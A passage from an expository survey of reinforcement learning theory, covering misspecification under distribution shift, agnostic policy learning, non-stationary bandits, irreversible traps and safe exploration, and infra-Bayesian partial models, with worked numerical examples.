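$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\max_g\frac1n\sum_{i:\,|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge3\varepsilon}\big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\big].$$

For the robot, $3\varepsilon=0.3$. In wide passages the two predictors differ by only 0.1, so the algorithm ignores those data, and the second predictor's small advantage there doesn't count. In narrow passages they differ by at least 0.39 and the first predictor is clearly better, so the algorithm chooses the first.

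With enough data, the new algorithm's squared error at test time is at most $17\varepsilon^2$, whatever the density ratio. For the robot, this bound is 0.17, not much better than 0.24, although the algorithm's actual error is far lower. The difference is larger when the modelling error is smaller and the shift is stronger. If $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=2{,}500$, least squares can have a squared error of nearly 0.25, while the new algorithm's bound is 0.0017.

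The method seems computationally intractable for large classes, because the set of data it uses changes abruptly as the predictors change. It also needs at least one predictor in the class to be accurate everywhere. If the best predictor is accurate only on average over the training data, no algorithm that must choose from the class can avoid the amplification.

Amortila and colleagues then use their regression method inside existing reinforcement learning algorithms. When the learner has only a fixed data set, this removes a factor of $\sqrt C$ from the loss that misspecification causes, where $C$ now compares the states and actions a policy would visit with those in the data. They obtain an analogous result for online learners in environments with low coverability, where a single distribution over states and actions covers everything that any policy in the class is likely to visit.

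This is consistent with the unavoidable factor of $\sqrt d$ because the two results rely on different kinds of coverage. In the linear bandit, the tested actions cover all directions in feature space without covering all the actions. For the best choice of tests, the coverage coefficient in feature space is $d$, and the error grows by its square root. Covering a million separate actions would give a coefficient of a million. Disagreement-based regression would then keep the final error small, but its data requirement grows with that coefficient, so the learner would have to test the actions more or less one by one.

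### Competing with the best policy in a class

All these bounds need some model of rewards or values that is close to the truth. An agnostic guarantee does without one. The learner receives a class $\Pi$ of policies and has to do nearly as well as the best of them, even if they are all far from optimal. (One can recast some agnostic guarantees as guarantees about partial models.)

Such guarantees are routine in supervised learning. Suppose the goal is to choose from a million classifiers one whose error rate is within 0.1 of the lowest among them. About 3,500 labelled examples are enough to do this with 95% probability, even if none of the classifiers is accurate. Each example can be used to test every classifier, because one can check what each would have predicted. The number of examples needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

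In each episode, a reinforcement learner observes only what follows the actions it takes. For example, suppose the policy class consists of every fixed sequence of 20 left or right turns, which is about a million policies. If only one sequence leads to the reward, each episode tests just one policy, and the learner needs about 500,000 episodes on average to find the rewarding sequence, even though the class contains the optimal policy.

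Some large classes are much easier. Gene Li's thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies spanning capacity, a measure of this difference. The spanning capacity $C(\Pi)$ is the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in $\Pi$ can reach at a single step of any deterministic environment. For the million turn sequences it is about a million, because each can lead to a different place.

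Now take a million policies that each go right in one particular state and left everywhere else. In a deterministic environment, they all follow the same path until one of them reaches its special state. That policy goes right there, then left for the rest of the episode. At most one new branch appears at each step, so with $H$ steps the spanning capacity is $H+1$, or 21 for 20 steps. *Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning*, a note on the open problem from Li's thesis, works through this and similar examples.

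With a simulator, spanning capacity largely settles how much data a learner needs. To get within $\alpha$ of the best policy in the class with probability $1-\delta$, a learner needs at most of order

$$\frac{H\,C(\Pi)}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

samples, and no learner can avoid a number of order $C(\Pi)\ln(1/\delta)/\alpha^2$.

The upper bound comes from letting the learner draw one random outcome for each state and action that the policies can reach. Fixing these outcomes gives a deterministic, or frozen, environment in which the learner can work out the return of every policy in the class. Each frozen environment takes at most $H\,C(\Pi)$ samples, or 420 in the example, and plays the same role as a labelled example in supervised learning. About 3,500 frozen environments would be enough for a million policies, for a total of about 1.5 million samples. Running each policy separately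 for 3,500 episodes would take 3.5 billion episodes.

An online learner can't do this, because it can't go back to a state and try the other action. Jia, Li and colleagues proved that the number of episodes the learner needs can exceed any fixed polynomial in the spanning capacity and the other usual quantities. In the worst cases they construct, it needs at least a twentieth as many episodes as there are policies, so it can do little better than trying them one at a time. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* compares the construction to a combination lock with rich observations. Reward depends on a long sequence of correct actions, as at the password terminal, and the observations vary so much that they hardly help the learner recognise where it is.

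The same researchers found that online learning is efficient when the spanning capacity is small and the policy class also has what they call the sunflower property. A class has this property if it contains a small core of policies such that every policy in the class behaves like some member of the core except in a few special states. The learner can then reuse data from the core policies and explore each policy's special states separately. The million policies with one special state each have this property. The sunflower property isn't sufficient by itself, because some classes with it have exponentially large spanning capacity.

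Results from 2025 show that a learner can need exponentially many samples even if it can return to any state it has already visited. This is true both for agnostic learning and for learning with a policy class that contains the optimal policy. By contrast, *An Incomplete Theory for RL* reports that this kind of access is enough for efficient learning if the learner has a class containing the true value function and the environment has low coverability.

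Another kind of access lets the learner start episodes from a distribution that covers the state space well. Agnostic learning remains intractable, but the proof depends on the optimal policy being outside the class. It is not known whether learning becomes tractable when the class contains the optimal policy, though two classical algorithms fail in that case. Combining both kinds of access does help when a small number of hidden states generate the observations and each observation identifies its hidden state. The learner can then build a small model that approximates the value of every policy in the class.

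The main question from Li's thesis is whether low spanning capacity still gives an online learner a weaker guarantee. The conjectured number of episodes is

$$\alpha^{-O(\ln C(\Pi))}$$

times a polynomial in the number of steps, $\ln|\Pi|$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$. This is equivalent to a power of $C(\Pi)$ whose exponent grows as the learner demands more accuracy, so the known lower bound doesn't exclude it. *Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning* describes the problem as still open in March 2026. The note also states, leaving the proof to a supplement, that online learning is efficient relative to spanning capacity when a policy's choices at one step place no restriction on its choices at later steps. The unresolved cases are classes in which they do, as in the example where going right once means going left everywhere else.

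## Changing environments and irreversible actions

If the environment changes, matching the best policy in a class may be too weak a goal. Suppose one of two slot-machine arms gives a reward of 1 in every round and the other gives nothing, and the arms swap rewards every 1,000 rounds. Always choosing the same arm earns a reward in half the rounds, while switching on schedule earns one in every round. A learner could therefore match the best single arm and still miss half the available reward.

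Dynamic regret uses the harder benchmark. Let $\mu_t^k$ be the average payout of arm $k$ in round $t$, and let $a_t$ be the arm the learner pulls. The dynamic regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_k\mu_t^k-\mathbb E\big[\mu_t^{a_t}\big]\Big).$$

When payouts change on a schedule the learner can't influence, this equals the regret $R_T$ used so far. A learner that doesn't know the schedule can't avoid some loss, and the size of that loss depends on how fast the payouts change.

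### How much change a learner can follow

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure change by a variation budget $V$, which limits the total movement of the average payouts:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\big|\mu_t^k-\mu_{t+1}^k\big|\le V.$$

A single swap of two arms with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 uses 0.1 of the budget. The change may be abrupt or gradual.

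They prove that with $K$ arms, the lowest worst-case dynamic regret is of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a factor that is logarithmic in $K$. To see where the exponents come from, divide the $T$ rounds into stretches of $n$ rounds. In each stretch, one arm chosen at random pays $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ on average and the others pay $\tfrac12$. A learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls to detect a gap of $\varepsilon$, so if $n=1/\varepsilon^2$, the stretch ends just as the learner could have found the better arm. The learner therefore loses about $\varepsilon$ per round. There are $T/n=T\varepsilon^2$ stretches, and each new one uses $\varepsilon$ of the budget, so $V=T\varepsilon^3$. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a loss per round of

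$$\varepsilon=(V/T)^{1/3},$$

which adds up to $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, a million rounds look like this:

| Total change $V$ | Length of a stretch | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 rounds | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 rounds | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 round | 1 |

The last row guarantees nothing, since no learner can lose more than 1 per round. It also lies just outside the theorem, which covers budgets up to $T/K$. In an unchanging bandit the corresponding loss is about 0.001 per round, so a total change of only 1, spread over a million rounds in the worst way, can make the loss ten times as large.

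The loss per round depends only on $V/T$, the average change per round. If the world keeps drifting at the same average rate forever, worst-case regret grows linearly, so the class of such environments isn't learnable. Yet at a drift of one millionth per round, the unavoidable loss is only about 0.01 per round, and a learner with so small a loss can reasonably be called effective. Sublinear regret is therefore too strict a test for a world that never stops changing, and it makes more sense to measure how far the learner's loss exceeds the unavoidable minimum.

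### Forgetting and its price

The tester from the two-armed bandit lost about 1,500 units of reward after the arms swapped, because it gave old pulls as much weight as new ones. Besbes and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by running a standard bandit method for a fixed number of rounds, discarding everything it has learned, and starting again. For two arms, a million rounds and $V=1$, it restarts about every 11,000 rounds. In simulations with two arms whose payouts rose and fell smoothly, its regret grew roughly as $T^{0.7}$ while $V$ stayed fixed, close to the predicted exponent of two thirds.

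A learner can also forget gradually, by averaging only over a recent window of pulls or by discounting older ones. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that resetting, windows and discounting can all achieve the best possible order of regret.

All of them lose some reward when the environment doesn't change. Suppose the tester restarts every 4,000 rounds. If the arms swap after round 10,000, the next restart comes 2,000 rounds later, so the tester loses at most 200 units to stale data instead of 1,500. But each restart also repeats the heavy testing of the early rounds, which loses about 63 units per block. Over a million rounds without any change, the restarting tester loses about 16,000 units, while the original loses about 1,000.

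Besides the loss from forgetting, the learner loses reward when it checks whether arms it has stopped pulling have improved. Suppose there is no noise, the left arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the right arm gives 0 but may at some point jump to 1 and stay there. If the learner checks the right arm every $n$ rounds, it loses up to $0.5\,T/n$ in total from the checks and up to $0.5\,n$ from the delay in noticing a jump. Among evenly spaced schedules for a million rounds, checking every 1,000 rounds is best, with a worst-case loss of about 1,000. The learner has to keep checking even though one pull reveals an arm's current reward exactly. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) analyses this monitoring loss in general and shows that in noise-free problems a single policy can't match, for every possible amount of change, the results of policies designed for that amount.

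### Change in environments with states

In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the distribution of the reward and the next state. A change can then affect where actions lead as well as what they pay. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, obtain a dynamic regret of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{LT},\;V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\big\}$$

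for bandits and for decision processes that restart in episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. Here $L$ is one more than the number of changes, and $V$ also counts changes in the transition probabilities. With a single change in a million rounds, the first expression is about 1,400, or 0.0014 per round.

The learner doesn't need to know $L$ or $V$ beforehand, which is the main improvement over earlier work. The method, MASTER, schedules many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm with different lifespans and always follows the current copy with the shortest lifespan. Short-lived copies can reveal large changes quickly, while long-lived copies can reveal small ones. MASTER restarts everything if a finished copy has earned much more than the learner had estimated to be possible, which suggests that the environment has improved. It also restarts if recent rewards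 fall far short of the estimates, which suggests that the environment has got worse.

The result is weaker if the process never restarts. The learner must be able to reach every state from every other. It must also be given either the amount by which the world changes or an upper limit on the diameter, which is the longest expected travel time between two states by the best route. Without this information, the bound has an extra term of order $T^{3/4}$, or about 0.03 per round over a million rounds.

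Ignoring constants is misleading here. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) includes them and shows that MASTER's two tests can't detect any change unless the learner runs for at least 1.24 billion rounds. With the settings proposed for a two-armed bandit, the minimum is 143 billion. In shorter runs, MASTER performs much like an algorithm that restarts at random. The proven regret bound is larger than $T$ until $T$ reaches about $4\times10^{14}$, so it guarantees nothing for shorter runs. In the paper's bandit simulations, methods that use statistical tests designed to detect changes quickly did consistently better than MASTER. The theorem establishes what is possible in the long run, but it gives no reason to expect MASTER to lose 0.0014 per round after a million rounds.

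### Opponents that hide their moves

The budget $V$ is of little use against an opponent who can behave differently every time. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study a learner that plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each and never sees the opponent's actions. They compare it with the best fixed policy in hindsight, and prove that in some games every learner has a regret of at least order

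$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^HK},\,K\big\}.$$

In the game behind the proof, the learner sees a label of 0 or 1 at each step and picks one of two actions. A secret string of $H$ bits, the same in every episode, determines which action is right for each label. The opponent uses fresh coin flips to decide which label follows a right action and which follows a wrong one, so the learner can't tell from the labels whether it has made a mistake. It can learn only from the reward at the end, which is high only if every action was right. With 20 steps there are about a million possible strings, and regret grows linearly for about the first million episodes.

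This opponent only flips coins and doesn't adapt to the learner. The bound also applies to adaptive opponents, since they can flip coins too, and it would apply to a learner with unlimited computing power.

The problem becomes manageable if the learner is compared with a lower benchmark, such as the minimax value of the game, which is the most a player can guarantee on average against any opponent. In the game of matching heads and tails, this value is one half per round. Tian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose regret against the minimax value grows as $K^{2/3}$, however many actions the opponent has. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) avoids the exponential bound in a similar way, by comparing the learner with the best reward it could guarantee under a partial model. The disadvantage of the minimax benchmark is that a learner can meet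 it by winning only half its rounds against an opponent who always shows heads, even though it could win every round.

A benchmark chosen in hindsight can also be unreasonably strong. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives an example in which the opponent picks all its moves at random and the learner earns 1 if its last move in an episode matches the opponent's. The paper compares the learner with policies that can depend on the opponent's earlier moves in the episode. Over 1,000 episodes of 20 steps each, the opponent rarely repeats the same first 19 moves, so a lookup table written afterward can use those moves to "predict" nearly every last move. The table wins almost 1,000 times, while any learner wins about 500, even if the opponent reveals its full plan after each episode.

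The table only records coin flips, so this regret of 500 isn't evidence of a fault in the learner. Measured against the best policy for an opponent known to play at random, the learner has no regret. Tian and colleagues' lower bound is more serious, because there the best policy uses a real regularity, the secret string, which the learner cannot discover quickly. The 2022 paper also proves that sublinear regret is possible when either the set of comparison policies or the set of the opponent's possible policies is small enough.

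### Learning that never stops

In most of these problems, a learner that settles on one behaviour eventually does worse than one that keeps adapting. Abel, Precup and colleagues use this idea to define continual reinforcement learning formally. They first choose a set of base policies, called a basis, such as all the policies that a given neural network can represent. They can then describe any learner as switching between base policies as its history grows. The learner stops learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like a single base policy forever. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best available learners ever stops learning in this sense.

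Their example has ten decision processes that share the same states and actions but differ in where the actions lead and what rewards they give. At each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that another process takes over, and the learner can't observe which one is active. They tested Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state and moves it a step towards each new result. A version with a constant step size earned more reward than one whose steps shrank towards zero. The tester has the same weakness as the version with shrinking steps, because each new pull changes a running average by less than the one before.

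Whether a learner has stopped learning depends on the choice of basis. If the basis includes the complete learning algorithm as one of its policies, the learner settles on that policy in the first round and, by this definition, never learns. Abel, Precup and colleagues accept this dependence, but argue that computing resources and the system's design usually make some choice of basis natural, such as the network's possible weights.

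The definition identifies problems in which a learner has to keep changing its behaviour, but constant change does not guarantee success. A learner that switched between base policies at random forever would count as always learning. So would a neural network that kept updating while gradually losing its ability to learn from new data, a problem known as loss of plasticity.

### What a learner must know in order to adapt

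Two theorems suggest that a system that copes with enough variety must contain information about how its environment works. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a system that makes a decision in a world described by a causal model. The model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. A shift is an intervention on this world, such as setting a variable to a fixed value, flipping it or adding noise.

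An example shows how the system's decisions can reveal the model. A robot chooses between two corridors. The left one earns 1 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked, and the right one always earns 0.5. On days with a delivery, the left corridor is blocked with probability 0.8. An observer doesn't know this number, but can find out what the robot would do in altered versions of the world. In one series, a delivery takes place with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise somebody clears the corridor. The left corridor is then blocked with probability $0.8\lambda$, so an optimal robot goes left when $\lambda$ is below 0.625 and right when it is above. From the point at which the choice flips, the observer can calculate

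$$\frac{0.5}{0.625}=0.8.$$

A similar series for days without a delivery gives the other probability. If the two differ, deliveries influence the corridor.

Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. Given optimal decisions under every mixture of such interventions, one can reconstruct the causal model of all the variables that affect the reward, except in finely tuned cases. If the decisions have regret of at most $\delta$, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities are proportional to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, though weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out low-regret decisions for each shift.

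The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't influence the variables that determine the reward. This assumption can hold for a system that classifies images, but it excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions affect later states. The theorem also assumes that the system has a good policy for every shifted environment. A system that acts well as soon as it knows what has changed must already have the relevant information. An online learner that learns each new environment by trial and error could be getting that information from the new data instead, so we can infer less from the theorem about what information it had before the shift.

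Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover actions that affect later states. Their environment has finitely many states, all of them visible, its rules never change, and the system can get from any state to any other. The system receives goals that consist of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. It achieves each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability of the best possible policy. They prove that for a transition with true probability $P$, one can extract an estimate $\hat P$ from the system's policy with an error of at most

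$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The extraction method is to give the system two incompatible ways to succeed and observe which one it starts to pursue. For instance, a robot's first move might commit it to getting a green light either at most 30 times or more than 30 times in 100 presses of a button. Changing the number 30 until the robot's choice flips shows roughly how many green lights it acts as if it will get.

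For a transition with probability 0.5 and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 if the system can handle 101 subgoals, and about 0.007 if it can handle 10,001. For a rare transition with probability 0.01 and 101 subgoals, the permitted error is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a system can be competent at these goals and still act as if the event never happens. Systems that pursue only immediate outcomes don't have to contain a model at all. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals provides no useful information about the transition probabilities.

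These results connect the two definitions of an agent. Under the stated conditions, a system that is effective in the behavioural sense also contains a model, which is part of what the algorithmic definition requires. The system contains this model only in the sense that an outside procedure can compute it from the policy. Neither theorem shows that the system itself uses a model or plans with one. The 2024 theorem covers a narrower kind of decision but is closer to the behavioural definition, because an effective agent pursues a given goal in many environments, whereas the 2025 theorem concerns many goals in one environment.

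Having a model doesn't guarantee that a learner is effective. The Bayesian learner with three arms had explicit models and planned with them, yet it never pulled the best arm. A learner needs a model that is accurate about the things its reward depends on.

### A mistake that lasts forever

Wei and Luo's result for processes that never restart and the 2025 theorem both assume that the learner can reach any state from any other. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a pair of environments to show what happens to regret bounds without this assumption. In the first, action A leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every round, action B leads to a state that gives 0, and the learner can never leave either state. The second environment swaps the two actions.

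Suppose a learner chooses A with probability $p$ in the first round. Its expected regret after $T$ rounds is $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and $pT$ in the second. These add up to $T$, so every learner has an expected regret of at least $T/2$, half of the achievable reward, in at least one of the two environments. A learner that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of exactly $T/2$ in both.

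This learner's hypotheses and updating are sound. One of its two hypotheses is true, the rules never change, and it learns with certainty from a single observation which environment it is in, but too late for the information to be useful. The loss of $T/2$ is a limit on every algorithm, provided that the designers had no way of knowing which environment the learner would face.

Traps are especially common when other agents are involved, because those agents have memory. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that an environment is irreversible if its inhabitants never forget. For example, a supplier who has been cheated once may refuse to deal with that buyer ever again.

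The password terminal shows that a problem without traps can look much like one with traps for a long time. A password of 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 possible values. A learner that tries them one after another needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or 10.5 million keystrokes. After a million keystrokes, it has less than a 5% chance of having found the password. If the terminal gives a reward of 1 in every round once it is open, the learner's regret levels off at about 10.5 million on average. Its regret per round falls to 0.01 only after about a billion rounds, which take 33 years at one keystroke a second.

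Since every wrong attempt only sends the learner back to the start, its regret is still sublinear. If the terminal instead locks permanently after three wrong passwords, as many real ones do, the learner has about one chance in 350,000 of ever getting in, and otherwise it loses everything. Only the first terminal belongs to a learnable class, but over the first million rounds the learner does almost as badly there as at the second. The distinction therefore matters little to a learner with a limited lifetime.

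### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

One could respond to traps by judging a learner only on what it does from its present position. A learner is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in each of them, its expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the most that any policy could still achieve from the learner's current position. In the two-environment trap, every learner meets this standard after one round, even one stuck at 0 forever, because all policies earn the same from then on.

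Asymptotic optimality therefore ignores the damage a learner has already done, and in a broad class of environments it also pushes the learner towards doing more. Suppose a learner hasn't pulled a certain lever for a million rounds. The class includes an environment that is consistent with everything observed so far, but in which pulling the lever from now on yields the maximum reward forever. A learner that never pulled the lever again would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. Since the learner can't tell this environment from the true one without pulling the lever, it has to pull it again, and the same argument applies after the next million rounds.

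Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that asymptotically optimal learners must "try everything" infinitely often. They conclude that every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the learner. The learner's own destruction is one such event, so the learner is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for having lost access to its own destruction.

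The theorem needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, because a learner that could recognise that someone had decided to give it nearly maximal rewards forever could safely stop exploring. They say the conclusion applies to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without the assumption. They also note that "incapacitated" is a strange word for a chess program that can't destroy itself. The result is worrying only for learners whose actions could destroy them, such as a robot near a staircase.

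AIXI with a dogmatic prior had the opposite problem. It expected any deviation from its policy to be ruinous, so it never discovered the better arm. Exploring less protects a learner from real traps but can keep it from learning that other actions it avoids are safe. Without further information about which actions are dangerous, no exploration schedule can avoid both falling into traps and missing better actions in every environment.

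### Supplying the missing information

One proposal is to give the learner a mentor, usually a person, who can tell it what to do or take over in unfamiliar situations. In the two-environment trap, a mentor who knows the right action solves the problem with one answer. If the mentor is right 99% of the time, a learner that follows the advice loses 1% of the achievable reward on average instead of half. This works only if the mentor knows more about the dangers than the learner does and the learner asks before it acts. A learner that only imitates the mentor can't surpass the mentor's performance, so to do better it must at some point decide that an action is safe without having seen the mentor take it.

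Designers can also give the learner a set of actions they know to be safe. The learner explores only within this set and adds another action once it has learned enough to rule out a disaster. Suppose the trap has a gauge that the learner can read as often as it likes before choosing. The gauge shows "high" in 60% of readings in the first environment and 40% in the second. A learner that takes 1,000 readings and follows the majority has less than a one in 100 million chance of choosing wrongly. Over a million rounds, it loses about 1,000 units of reward that it could have earned during the readings. The number of readings it needs grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so this pair of environments is learnable even though both contain a trap.

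The gauge helps because it is safe to read in both environments and its readings depend on which environment the learner is in. Designers have to know in advance that reading it is safe. If opening the gauge's cover might set off the trap, the learner again cannot identify its environment without risking the trap. Safe observations can also be uninformative. For example, a robot may be unable to learn from level floors what happens when it drives down a staircase.

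A learner that has neither a mentor nor a safe way to gather information can still act on its prior. If it assigns 90% probability to the first environment, it should choose A. Its expected loss under that prior is 10% of the achievable reward, but it loses everything if it is in the second environment. Bayes-optimality remains a meaningful goal when no learner has sublinear regret, but how well it protects the learner depends on how accurately the prior reflects the real dangers.

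When actions can be irreversible, the Bayes-optimal policy is also hard to compute. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, approximating it is NP-hard even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses. No known method solves every NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A practical learner would need an approximation that works for the traps it is likely to meet, and its designers would have to know enough about those traps to choose that approximation.

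## Learning partial models with worst-case guarantees

Nearly every hypothesis in the earlier examples assigned an exact probability to each observation. A hypothesis can also describe a few regularities and leave everything else unspecified, as when a child learns that the stove burns without knowing how the weather works. Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Kosoy's research, is a theory of learners with such incomplete hypotheses. These learners judge an action by the worst expected result that a hypothesis allows.

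### Credal sets

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. A Bayesian would assign one probability to drawing red, perhaps 0.5. A more cautious person might say only that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The distributions consistent with that range form a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its boundary. The cautious person treats every member as possible without weighting them.

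The value of a bet is its lowest expected payoff over the set. A bet that pays \$100 on red is therefore worth \$40, and so is a bet that pays \$100 on black. No single probability can produce both values, because under any one distribution they would add up to \$100. Yet many people value both bets below the same bets on an urn they know to be half red. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses this pattern, known as the Ellsberg paradox, to motivate the decision rule. The approach is much older than infra-Bayesianism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes its history.

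Randomising can raise the guaranteed average payoff. If a correct guess of the colour wins \$100, always guessing red guarantees an average of \$40. Guessing by coin toss guarantees an average of \$50, because the coin is right half the time whatever the urn contains.

A credal set can be too wide to learn from. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that people who have no evidence and spread their belief over the whole interval from 0 to 1 cannot learn inductively in certain cases. Suppose someone's credal set for a coin contains priors of every strength in favour of tails. After a thousand heads in a row, some of those priors still put the probability of another head near zero, so the interval has hardly narrowed. An infra-Bayesian learner can avoid this by starting with many hypotheses, each with its own credal sets, and learning which of them fit the data.

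### The game with nature

A partial model $M$ maps each action $a$ to a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. In each round, the learner picks an action $a_t$, and "nature" picks any distribution in $M(a_t)$. The learner then sees an outcome $o_t$ drawn from that distribution and receives a reward $r(a_t,o_t)$ between 0 and 1.

Nature stands for everything the model does not specify. Its choice may depend on the whole history and on the action the learner has just taken, so it can behave like an opponent, though most applications have no actual opponent.

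The guaranteed value of an action and the maximin value of the model are

$$v_M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb E_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)],\qquad V_M=\max_a v_M(a).$$

Regret now measures how far the learner falls short of the maximin value in the worst environment that fits the model:

$$R_T(M)=\max_{\nu}\Big(T\,V_M-\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big).$$

Here $\nu$ ranges over all environments consistent with $M$, meaning that after every history, the outcome distribution of each action $a$ lies in $M(a)$. If each credal set contains only one distribution, this is ordinary bandit regret.

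The learner has a class of partial models and needs low regret for every one of them. Several models can be true at once. If an arm's average reward is 0.8, then "the average reward is at least 0.5" and "the average reward is at least 0.7" are both true. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret for every model in the class gets at least roughly the highest maximin value among the true models.

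Partial models weaken the realizability assumption. The guarantee applies as long as one partial description is true, and that description can omit whatever is too complex to simulate. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a robot cleans and cooks in a home. Fixed probabilities can describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. Describing the people requires a wider set of possibilities, partly because their behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them.

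In Matolcsi's simplest trigger example, action X earned 1 and action Y earned 0 whatever the observation, but a learner with low regret in every bandit could still play Y forever if the observations alternated. This changes if we add the partial model in which any observation can follow any action. Its maximin value is 1, because X always earns 1. A learner that played Y throughout some sequence of observations would have a regret of $T$ against this model, since nature could produce that sequence. Low regret therefore rules out the alternating trigger, the square-free one and all others like them.

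In most earlier work on robust Markov decision processes, each state and action also has a set of possible transitions, but the set is usually a ball around a central estimate. The learner trains on data from the central process, typically a simulator, and engineers then deploy it in a world that may differ by up to the radius of the ball. This requires an accurate simulator and a learner whose hypotheses include that simulator. Appel and Kosoy's learner instead acts in the real environment from the start and has to learn which sets describe that environment.

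With a partial model, the learner also doesn't need an approximation that is good in every state. Realistic approximations often fail outside some region of states, and a partial model can be precise inside that region while placing no constraints on what happens outside it.

### A third hypothesis for the three-arm learner

Adding a partial model can repair the Bayesian learner that kept switching between arms A and B and never pulled C.

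| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hypothesis 3 | at least 0.3 | at least 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Truth | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Hypothesis 3 is true, and under it arm C has the highest guaranteed reward. The new learner first tests the hypotheses that guarantee more reward, each on the arm that is best under that hypothesis. It pulls A 103 times and rejects hypothesis 1 if the average reward is below 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6. It then tests hypothesis 2 on B in the same way. If it rejects both, it pulls C from then on.

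Hoeffding's inequality limits the risk of error. The average of $n$ rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $n=103$ and $\varepsilon=0.15$, this is just under 1%. The same limit applies to the opposite error, rejecting hypothesis 1 when A's expected reward is 0.6. The two tests take 206 pulls and lose 0.1 per pull, or about 21 units in total, compared with the 1,000 units the Bayesian learner lost over 10,000 rounds.

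A fixed 1% risk of error in each test would still give linear regret, because a learner that wrongly kept hypothesis 1 could go on losing 0.1 per round. To prevent this, the tests must get longer as the horizon $T$ grows. With $\ln T/0.045$ pulls per arm, the risk in each test falls to $1/T$, and regret grows only logarithmically. This requires 205 pulls per arm for 10,000 rounds and 308 for a million, with total losses of about 41 and 62 units.

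A precise third hypothesis, with payouts of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, would also have fixed the Bayesian learner here. But it would become false as soon as the payout of A or B changed, while the partial model stays true as long as neither payout falls below 0.3.

If A and B can drift above 0.3, perhaps in response to the learner, the learner needs to keep checking any arm that passes its first check and leave it if the arm's running average falls below 0.45. The same 1% limit covers all these later checks together. If A fails the first check, the learner loses at most about 10 units on average. If A passes and later gets worse, the learner leaves with an average of about 0.45, which is more than C would have given.

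Suppose A yields a reward of 0.5 for 103 pulls and then drops to 0.3. Its running average falls to 0.45 after about 34 more pulls. By then the learner has received about 62 units of reward from A, whereas the same number of pulls of C would have yielded about 55. The learner's average therefore stays at 0.4 or above however the rewards of A and B change, apart from the initial loss of about 21 units and the small risk of error.

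This guarantee is weaker than low dynamic regret. If A rises to 0.5 after the learner has rejected it, the learner stays with C and gets 0.1 less per round than it would from A. Its maximin regret does not grow, because hypothesis 3 never guaranteed more than 0.4.

The lower limits on A and B affect only how much the learner can lose by testing. If hypothesis 3 did not constrain those arms, C would still be the best guaranteed choice under it, but each test pull could lose 0.4, and the initial loss could reach about 82 units.

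### More arms than a learner can test

Algorithms for adversarial bandits already give good guarantees when the number of arms is small. If there are infinitely many arms, the learner needs some structure that connects them.

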